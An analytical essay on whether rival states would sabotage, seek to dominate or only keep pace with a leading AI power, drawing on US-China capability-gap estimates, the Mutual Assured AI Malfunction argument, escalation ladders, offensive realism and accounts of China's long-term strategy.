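# Whether rival states seek to destroy or to dominate a leading AI power

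## The question and its terms

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and several American companies openly aim to build systems that would outperform people at most or all mental tasks. A state that got such systems well ahead of everyone else might gain military and economic power that no other state could match. Scholars of international relations and AI policy disagree about what its rivals would do. Some expect rivals to wreck the leader's AI projects before they mature. Others expect them to take the lead themselves if they can and use it to dominate other states. A third group thinks that most rivals would only want to avoid being controlled by anyone else. Fear is a factor in all of these accounts, because a rival that intends to act must do so before anyone knows what the new system can do.

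Suppose a nuclear-armed state, B, learns from its spies that its adversary, A, is about four months from finishing an AI system that can do the work of A's best programmers and weapons designers. B's own project is six months behind A's. B's analysts cannot tell whether the system will work as A hopes, but they warn that it might give A a superiority that B could never undo.

B can race by moving chips, money and engineers into its own project and perhaps cutting its safety tests short. It can copy A's work, either by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by distillation, in which developers train their own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). B can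 also bargain, for instance by offering a deal in which both sides slow down or share the technology. It can sabotage the project in secret, or strike A's data centres openly with missiles. Or it can concede the lead and rely on its nuclear weapons to keep it safe. B could concede without despairing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, point out that a rival may expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up later or find some advantage outside AI.

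B can do several of these at once. For example, it could both race and steal, and keep bargaining while its hackers are inside A's networks.

### Aims, targets and means

People who ask whether rivals would "destroy or dominate" a leading AI power tend to conflate what the rival wants, what it attacks, and how it attacks.

A rival's aim is the outcome it wants. It may want to destroy the leading state, which means ending its existence as a functioning country or government. It may want to dominate, which means gaining lasting control over what another state can do. Or it may want only to avoid domination and keep its own freedom to decide, without seeking to destroy or dominate any other state.

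The target is either the leader's AI project or the state itself. Destroying the project means disabling the leader's AI development by sabotage, cyberattack or military strike while the state survives. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage any bid for an AI monopoly, concerns projects. Accepting it does not settle whether those rivals want the leading state to disappear.

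The means are theft, cyberattack, military strike and coercion (using threats to make the leader do something). Karl Mueller points out that some of these are much easier to hide than others in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Everyone would notice a large missile strike, but a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination could stay covert. A leader cannot easily deter an attack by threatening punishment if it may never learn who the attacker was.

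One means can serve several aims:

| Means | Target | A rival that wants to destroy the leading state | A rival that wants to dominate | A rival that wants to avoid domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The project, which goes on running | Gains tools for a later attack | Closes the gap, then tries to pull ahead | Restores parity and stops there |
| Cyberattack or sabotage | The project, or the state's power grid and military networks | Cripples defences before a war | Stalls the leader while its own project overtakes | Buys time to catch up or to negotiate |
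| Military strike | Data centres, or the state as a whole | Opens a general war | Removes its main competitor | Removes the one capability it fears |
| Coercion | The leader's government | Demands disarmament, then attacks | Demands lasting obedience | Demands a halt, inspections or shared access |

A government that finds foreign malware in one of its data centres learns something about a rival's skill but little about its intentions. The choice of target is slightly better evidence of those. An attacker that disables a training run and leaves cities and command centres alone probably does not want a general war, at least not yet. Two of the three aims remain possible, since a rival that wants to dominate and one that is merely frightened could both make that attack.

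### Decisive advantage, preventive attack and motive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Most of the definitions that Kreps and colleagues use describe a system that can perform a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people. The leading AI power is the state whose companies or agencies have the most capable AI systems. A rival is a state that trails it in AI and sees it as an adversary.

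Private companies build nearly all of these systems, but Patell and Guest still speak of states because a government can buy what the companies make and may grow closer to them as the technology gains military value, and because foreign governments may assume close ties even where few exist. They cite research that found Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a piece of American state power.

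A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all other states and to keep that ability indefinitely. Patell and Guest take their version of this definition from forthcoming work by Coates. The advantage must cover every lever of power, so a lead in codebreaking or drones would not qualify. It must also last, unlike the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which began in 1945 and ended within four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below the level it finds unacceptable, which requires several difficult technical feats at once. Coates concludes that AI is unlikely to provide all this, and Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear whether it could.

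Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike is feasible. To have this fear, according to Patell and Guest, a rival must believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival, which they call "trampling". Doubt about any of these weakens the case for attacking. In the example above, B's government might believe its spies about the four months but doubt that A would use the result to threaten B's survival.

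A state makes a preventive attack to stop a future shift of power, and a preemptive attack to answer an attack it believes is imminent. B's attack is preventive if it bombs A's data centres because it expects to be helpless in two years, and preemptive if it fires because it believes A's missiles will launch tonight. Short deadlines can blur the distinction. B might describe a strike in the last week before A switches on its new system as a response to an imminent danger. But unless B also expects A to attack, the strike is still preventive, because only the shift of power is imminent. A could promise never to use its new strength, but it has no obvious way to bind itself to that promise, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

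Motive is separate from timing. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and attacks only out of fear, while a dominance-seeking state would expand its control even if it felt safe. Either might launch a preventive attack, and the two attacks could look identical from outside. But the two kinds of state would respond differently to reassurance. A believable guarantee of safety removes the security-seeking state's reason to attack, whereas a dominance-seeking state may take advantage of it. Patell and Guest similarly distinguish between restrained and aggressive governments in the leading state, and add that a state can move from one kind to the other as its officials change or as more power comes within its reach. Governments also contain people of both kinds, so the labels describe tendencies.

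### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

The United States leads in AI, and China is its closest rival. Most estimates put China four to eight months behind, and they differ partly because the testers measure different things.

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that merges the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers have made every model at the frontier of that index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The data run to December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and the strongest Chinese models about 145.

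The most detailed results for 2026 come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US government. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. The model matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. On cyber tasks alone it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

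Sources disagree on whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's finding of a widening gap with the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, which showed a roughly constant one. It also warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's own estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six, which does not fit a steady widening well, but the July tests left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

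Several other measurements cover only cyber tasks, which matter here because cyberattack is one way an AI lead could become power over other states. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, also fell well short of the newest frontier models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

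Epoch AI found a shorter lag in general ability, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This is an indirect measure of the national gap, but a useful one because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

Comparisons of raw scores can make the lead look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed" and put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, had narrowed to 3% from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according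 to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

The size of a percentage gap like this depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI gave the same tests to China's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with some of the American model's safeguards switched off. The two scored 98.6% and 99.5% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, 41.7% and 80.1% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, and 21.4% and 57.2% on a test of building working cyberattacks from known flaws. The harder tests are the better guide to military and strategic advantage, and they show a large American lead that the mathematics scores alone would not reveal.

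The newest scores, from late November 2026, show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Some of that gap comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. The article also projects that tighter controls on chips and distillation could result in a nine-month lag. Rankings change quickly. The Korea Times noted that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the same index in July to ninth by mid-September.

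A lag of about six months in general ability is therefore a reasonable estimate for the middle of 2026, though the lag may have grown since. The estimate covers only models that outside testers can examine. A company's unfinished or unreleased system could be further ahead, and B is worried about that kind of system.

Nobody has established how long a lead would have to be to count as decisive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and getting no clear answer. If AI systems begin to speed up their own development, a small lead could compound into a very large one, a possibility Patell and Guest take seriously. Otherwise, a rival six months behind can expect to have much the same system half a year later, and has far less reason to risk a war over the lead.

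## The view that rivals will try to destroy a leading AI project

The best-known argument that rivals would attack a leader's AI project comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence alone. A state that tried could expect cyberattacks on its data centres and, if those failed to stop it, possibly missile strikes. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when each superpower knew that a nuclear attack on the other would bring a devastating attack on itself.

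### Why a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage

The argument begins with the danger to everyone outside the project. If A rushes to build a superintelligence, it may lose control of the system, which could then harm B as easily as A. If A keeps control, it gains a power that B may be unable to resist. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a summary of the paper, treats both outcomes as threats to the security of other states. B therefore has a reason to act whether it expects A to keep control or lose it.

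These two fears call for different remedies. A promise not to use the system for conquest might calm B, if B could believe it. But A's good intentions would not protect B from a system that A cannot control. To feel safe from that danger, B would also have to trust A's engineering, and even a close ally of A might not.

B also has little time. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Delaney writes that if AI systems sped up their own development and a small lead grew large, the leader could use its systems to disrupt its rivals' AI work while it built up an economic, an industrial and finally a military advantage, by which point B could no longer stop it. B's best chance comes earlier, while A's project still depends on ordinary buildings and power lines and A has no new weapons to defend them with. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes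 that great powers facing such shifts have sometimes started preventive wars.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also believe that AI projects are fairly easy to disable. Developers train the most capable models on huge numbers of chips, many of which sit in a few places. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists some American sites that companies are building or planning, including an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt, 13,000-acre campus in Montana. Sites that large are hard to hide, as are the power lines that feed them. An attacker might not need to damage the hardware. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own model with sensitive military work.

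Iran attacked commercial data centres on 1 March 2026, when its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes also cut the buildings' power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. But Iran was already in an armed conflict with the United States, and its state media said it targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations. The attack is therefore good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that a state at peace would start a war to stop a training run.

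If all these steps hold, A's bid for a monopoly is likely to end with its project wrecked, which gives A a reason not to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the AI superpowers' position. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar but gloomier result with a simple model. When the United States and China choose only once, each does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated.

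The analogy with nuclear weapons is loose. Under nuclear deterrence an attacker risks losing its cities, while under MAIM the leader mainly risks losing the AI it was trying to build. B's smaller threat is more believable because carrying it out is less likely to start a nuclear war, but A also risks less by ignoring it. Nuclear deterrence has held without any nuclear power carrying out its threat against another, whereas B might have to sabotage A's project several times before A took the threat seriously.

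### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival to begin with milder measures and go further only if those fail. B would start with espionage, since it has to know what A is building before it can decide whether to stop it. It would then try covert sabotage, which A's engineers might mistake for an ordinary fault. If that failed, B would turn to cyberattacks that it made little effort to hide, and then to missile strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them.

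Delaney's own list of six actions leaves out espionage and goes much further at the top:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. physical sabotage that nobody can trace, for instance by criminals whom the attacker has secretly hired
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
5. strikes on AI infrastructure with tactical nuclear weapons
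6. a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States

He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it. States routinely carry out cyberattacks against one another, but a missile strike on an adversary's civilian AI project would break with current practice.

Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, so the leader may not know where the rival's limit lies. A nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognise, but the leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which looks big enough to fight over. Delaney replies that a vague limit can still deter. NATO countries have never said exactly which intrusion would make them shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet he thinks Russia would intrude more often if it knew they would never fire. A few small acts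 of sabotage could also show the leader roughly where the limit is, and leave both governments time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

### A threat to the project, not to the state

On this view, the rival wants to stop the project, not to destroy the leading state. It acts to avoid being dominated, and it would be satisfied if A abandoned superintelligence and remained a rich and powerful country. Its aim is much like that of the rivals in the third view, which only want to keep up, but it is willing to use sabotage and force.

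The distinction between attacking an AI project and attacking the country is harder to maintain near the top of the escalation ladder. A blast that disabled electronics across a continent would shut down hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries along with the data centres. B might still say that it only wanted to stop an AI project, but A's government would have strong reason to treat the blast as an attack on the country.

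A rival's handling of its own AI project is a useful clue to its motive. A state that fears superintelligence itself, or fears being dominated by whoever builds it, should be willing to stop its own work if the leader stops too. Delaney expects China to accept that bargain if it is worried enough to attack. He also warns that the United States would probably retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. A rival that did this would look much more like one that wants to dominate.

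Delaney suggests that Russia may have a stronger reason than China to attack a leading project, because Russia has no hope of catching up in AI. The largest threat to the leader's data centres may therefore not come from the state in second place.

### Delaney's three claims

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make several claims at once, and their critics have not always attacked the same ones. Delaney separates the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

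1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects to prevent this.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He concludes that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because Chinese threats or attacks will stop it. He also concludes that the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about.

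The first claim is about what China expects, so it could be true even if superintelligence turned out to be disappointing. Delaney counts it as true only if China expects either that the Communist Party will fall from power or that China will cease to be a great power, and he gives it a probability of about 70%. China has capable spies, and American companies probably cannot hide their technical progress from them. But China may not notice in time if progress is too fast, and the United States may never get far enough ahead to be frightening if it is too slow. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Nuclear weapons might keep China safe in any case, depending on whether AI could defeat a nuclear force that can retaliate.

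Delaney gives a probability of about 60% to the second claim, which requires that Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. He thinks China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, since Washington has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as threats to its core interests. However, even if the United States had a large enough advantage to guarantee victory, it might decide that crushing China was not worth the harm it would suffer in the process. China might also fear American retaliation, or believe that it could stay close behind by copying or stealing what the Americans built. Its leaders would have to rethink much of their foreign and military policy before ordering missile strikes on another nuclear power's companies. Delaney thinks they would find this less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

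Delaney also gives the third claim about 60%. He argues that American voters care little about achieving global supremacy through AI and would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. A settlement that left both countries powerful would still give the United States most of what it wants. But American leaders might see giving in as weakness, or think China is bluffing because many of its past "final warnings" had little consequence. They might also continue the work underground or spread it across many sites.

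Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives Delaney's estimate of a roughly one-in-four chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are rough personal judgements, but they have implications that he does not spell out. The first two together imply a 42% chance of an effective Chinese attack. The United States does not back down in 40% of the cases with such an attack, or about 17% of all cases. That is the most dangerous outcome, because each side has then acted on its threats and neither has got what it wanted.

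A six-month delay is also a much weaker result than the descriptive conclusion that the United States will not build superintelligence alone. Six months is about the American lead in mid-2026. An attack that delayed the United States by that much could let China catch up, but it would not stop either country from building superintelligence. Stopping them would require the threat to last for years and each government to be confident that the other had no secret project.

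The argument depends most on the second claim. The first explains the fear, but a government could share that fear and respond by racing, stealing or building more nuclear weapons. The third concerns what happens after an attack, but China's expectations about it also affect the decision to attack. If Beijing thinks that Washington would retaliate hard, it has less reason to attack. The two 60% figures are therefore linked, and a confident American threat of retaliation would lower both. The second claim is also in doubt because an attack might not come in time or do lasting damage.

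### A forecast and a policy

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as both a diagnosis and a prescription, but a person can accept either one without the other. Someone might expect China to bomb American data centres and consider this a catastrophe to avoid almost no matter what. Others might think China unlikely to attack but wish the threat were more credible, because a credible threat would slow a reckless race.

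Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends that the United States warn rivals that it will retaliate against any destabilising AI project, and that it expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and monitor adversaries' programmes. The article also calls for tighter export controls on AI chips, which it compares to uranium, and a stronger American AI industry. One stated purpose is to maintain strategic advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast that the threat of sabotage will restrain every state that seeks a monopoly, including the United States. A rival could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to prevent sabotage of its own project while remaining free to sabotage others.

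Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how one values three outcomes that Delaney describes. In the first, sabotage leads to a nuclear war. In the second, the United States and China agree to slow down, which gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In the third, China does not attack and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

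His comparison can be simplified into an inequality. Let *w* be the chance that MAIM ends in nuclear war, *m* the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, and *r* the chance of solving it in a race. Suppose that a future shared with China is worth as much as one that the United States dominates, and that nuclear war and failed alignment are both worth nothing. MAIM is then the better path when

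(1 − *w*) × *m* > *r*

If the extra time raised the chance of success from 50% to 70%, MAIM would be better as long as the chance of nuclear war stayed below about 29%. These numbers are invented, and the assumptions are easy to dispute. Someone who thinks Chinese influence over the future would be very bad will accept much less risk for the sake of MAIM, as will someone who thinks a nuclear war would be worse than an ordinary failure because of its effects on later generations. But the formula also assumes that racing carries no risk of war, which favours racing.

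Preferring MAIM and preferring to race lead to opposite advice about data centres. A government that wanted MAIM to work would put them in remote places, so that an attack killed fewer people and was less likely to lead to a wider war. Delaney adds that it would stop short of the strictest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can spy on a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need for missiles. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation, while trying to convince China's leaders that it did not plan to crush their country. Both governments would benefit from alignment research and from better ways to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

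### When the United States is behind

In most writing on MAIM, China attacks an American project. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also considers the reverse. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, asks what the United States should do if China is close to AGI or gets it first.

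According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggests that AGI is inevitable, but CNAS says the study makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and works out the consequences. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make the state that owns it dominant. The state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power and influence, which could prove too costly or fail.

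Only two of the nine recommendations concern interference with a Chinese project. One is to rehearse, in an exercise, when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project, though Stokes does not recommend launching an attack. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The rest include channels for talking to China about AI, better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, and programmes to cushion its effects on society.

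Stokes discusses attacks in detail and ranks them by risk. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" sabotages the leader's systems by sending people into its facilities or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, partly because states already accept them to some degree as normal practice below the threshold of war, according to a Bulgarian account, Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*. He calls strikes with missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. Ordinary munitions could destroy the buildings, but bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. According to Dir.bg, the study does not consider China's likely response.

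This is close to the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, with an American government doing the escalating. Theft fits the ladder less well, because a state that wants to steal AGI would gain nothing by destroying the only working copy before it had taken one. In Stokes's account, the United States therefore prepares both to stop a Chinese project and to copy it, and its choice would depend on how late it discovered that it had fallen behind.

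The study is also relevant to Delaney's first claim. Stokes wants the trailing state's government to work out how it would attack, even though he does not assume that the state would lose nearly all its power. A state may begin planning an attack because of much weaker fears than the 70% claim describes, though it would probably need stronger fears to order one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports an exercise about a Chinese push for AGI in which participants' views about the advantage of being first shaped how seriously they considered responses that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last.

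### The Chinese reaction

Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the idea of military strikes on data centres a dangerous delusion and said that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that the United States and China are both nuclear powers, and warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any other country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It saw the study as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from disputes over rules to fantasies of force, and called for more international cooperation on AI.

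The editorial paid particular attention to Stokes's connections. CNAS has long advised the US government, and one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific. Global Times thought that ideas from the study could become official policy as people moved between the think tank and the government. So a planning exercise that Stokes presents as prudent may look in Beijing like an early draft of a war plan. Global Times also wrote of a "preemptive strike", although striking China's data centres because China was close to AGI would be preventive.

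A second Chinese article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网), made a similar complaint under a headline that calls the proposal extremely reckless. It objected that the study used a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and that this pushed technological competition directly towards a hot war. Some Americans agreed, including William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who said that striking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

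Both Chinese articles treat a strike on data centres as an attack on the country, and neither suggests that China should slow its AI work to avoid one. Global Times wrote that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. Neither article is a government statement, and newspapers can respond fiercely to threats that their governments would handle quietly. But if a Chinese government in the lead took the same view, an American strike would be more likely to start a war than to produce the negotiated slowdown that supporters of MAIM hope for.

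## The view that rivals want to dominate

Some writers expect certain rivals to want the most capable AI systems for themselves, so that they can use them to control other states. Americans who hold this view usually have China in mind, and Chinese officials and commentators make much the same charge against the United States. A rival with this aim would differ from one that attacks a leading AI project out of fear, which would be content if nobody built a superintelligence.

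### Why a state might seek primacy

This view draws on offensive realism, a theory the political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). It holds that great powers keep seeking more power because nobody can guarantee their safety. Mearsheimer assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that every great power has some ability to attack the others, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want to survive, and that they act rationally to do so.

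In *A Calculus of Power*, Gowan gives Mearsheimer's two reasons for thinking that a state in this position would not settle for a balance of power. It cannot know how large a margin over its neighbours would be safe, or predict what a rival will be able to do in ten or twenty years. Mearsheimer concludes that for great powers "the best way to ensure their security is to achieve hegemony now", which means becoming so strong that no other power can challenge them.

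AI makes both problems worse. Qian's contacts in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, and few people would claim to know what a rival's AI will be able to do in five years, let alone twenty. If a trailing state reasoned as Mearsheimer expects, it would not stop after catching up, because the next model could put it behind again. It would try to take the lead and then extend it.

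Mearsheimer's theory makes the distinction between security-seeking and dominance-seeking states less useful. The states in his theory act out of fear, but they never feel safe, so they behave like states that would expand even if they did. If he is right, good intentions in Beijing or Washington matter little, because a promise of safety that nobody could enforce would not satisfy either government.

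History supports the theory only in part. Mearsheimer describes five great powers that, over 150 years, took almost every good opportunity to expand. *Offensive Realism*, a review in the Catholic magazine *America*, objects that Britain did not overrun Europe in the nineteenth century and that the United States did not try to conquer territory in Europe or Asia in the first half of the twentieth. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder calls Mearsheimer's book "a major theoretical advance" but finds its pessimism not fully justified, partly because it neglects much of what states do besides compete for power and security.

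Mearsheimer answers that oceans make it very hard to conquer distant regions, so a great power can realistically hope to dominate only its own. The political scientist Christopher Layne doubts that regional dominance would satisfy such a power. *Offensive realism*, an encyclopedia article, summarises his objection that the same oceans apparently do not stop others from threatening the United States at home, so even a regional hegemon would feel pushed to seek global hegemony. AI could make Layne's view more plausible, because a state that could disable other countries' networks and weapons from its own data centres would not need to send an army overseas. Whether AI can provide that kind of power is a technical question outside the scope of a theory of motives.

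### China's long-term strategy

Offensive realism applies to every great power, so it gives no special reason to fear China. Doshi (2021) tries to supply one in the introduction to his book *The long game*. Doshi, who later served in the Biden administration, argues that China has been working since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and now worldwide. He collected and digitised many Communist Party documents, including memoirs and the daily records of senior officials. He looks for evidence of a strategy in authoritative texts, in institutions able to carry it out, and in China's actions.

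He finds three stages:

1. From 1989 to 2008, China tried to blunt American power over it. The Tiananmen Square massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had convinced its leaders that the United States was their greatest threat. They bought mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles, and joined regional organisations partly in order to stall them.
2. From 2008 to 2016, after the financial crisis made the United States look weaker, China began to build its own order in Asia, with aircraft carriers, overseas bases and a new development bank.
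3. Since Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election in 2016, China has extended both efforts to the whole world, with the aim of replacing the United States as the leading state by 2049.

Since 2017, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has spoken of "great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局). In January 2021 he said that "time and momentum are on our side". Doshi expects China to seek the "commanding heights" of a new industrial revolution, including AI and quantum computing. This fits the goal the Chinese government set in 2017 of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

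The timing of these stages is the best evidence in Doshi's account that China wants more than safety. A state that acted only from fear should become less ambitious as the threat recedes, but China became more ambitious each time its leaders thought American power had weakened. The third stage is less clear evidence than the second, because Party leaders also believed by then that the United States was beginning to recognize the Chinese challenge. A frightened state might also use a quiet period to prepare for a worse one, as Mearsheimer would predict.

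Even if Doshi is right, displacing the United States is different from dominating it. In the Asian order he describes, American forces would leave Japan and Korea, American alliances would end, Taiwan would come under Beijing's control and China's neighbours would defer to it. China would then dominate its neighbours. Globally, he foresees Chinese "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world, which might later spread to industrial countries. The United States would lose its leading position and many of its friends, but China would not necessarily control American domestic affairs. Doshi's bleakest image, of a deindustrialised America living off commodities and tourism like a Latin American republic, comes from the American writer Michael Lind and not from a Party document. The strategies Doshi describes are also short of war.

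Other China scholars doubt that such a strategy exists. Doshi quotes Wang Jisi, a former dean at Peking University, who thinks that no single strategy could cover all of China's interests, and Michael Swaine, an American analyst, who wrote in 2018 that "no conclusive evidence exists" of a Chinese goal to eject the United States from Asia and subjugate the region. Chinese leaders have long denied any wish to rule others. *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy*, Mattis's (2021) review of Doshi's book, opens with a line from Deng Xiaoping's 1974 speech to the United Nations. Deng imagined a future China that might "play the tyrant in the world" and urged other peoples to oppose it if it did. He was speaking for a poor country that had little chance of becoming such a tyrant, so he risked little by saying this.

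### How an authoritarian lead might become permanent

Doshi describes a contest that lasts decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI could settle it much faster. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he makes two arguments that are easy to confuse.

AI could strengthen a government's power over its own people. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. AI could do their work without refusing. It could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, while armed drones followed people around. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would find such a government very hard to overthrow.

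His other argument is about power over foreign states. He imagines one state's military controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a large population of highly intelligent AI systems. If no other state had anything similar, he thinks a war against that state would be like one between mice and humans. And if AI speeds up its own development, the leader's advantage might become permanent. A dictatorship that gained both kinds of power could rule the world indefinitely.

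Repression at home and domination abroad could each happen without the other. Amodei points out that several autocracies with equally good AI might each repress their own people permanently, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while none could overpower the rest. This would be a disaster for the people living there, but it would not be domination of one state by another, which requires a lead that keeps growing.

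Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying potential abuser of AI, ahead of democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. China has the second most capable AI industry, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state that it has used to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. These facts are good evidence of how the Party treats people it already rules, but much weaker evidence that it wants to rule anyone else.

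Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, adds some military evidence. Chinese strategists see AI as the way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. China's army is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also cites Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, exports of surveillance technology to other autocracies, and tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips. It infers that the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, which seems right. But a state might want a better army than America's to win a war over Taiwan, or to keep the United States out of one, without planning to control the United States.

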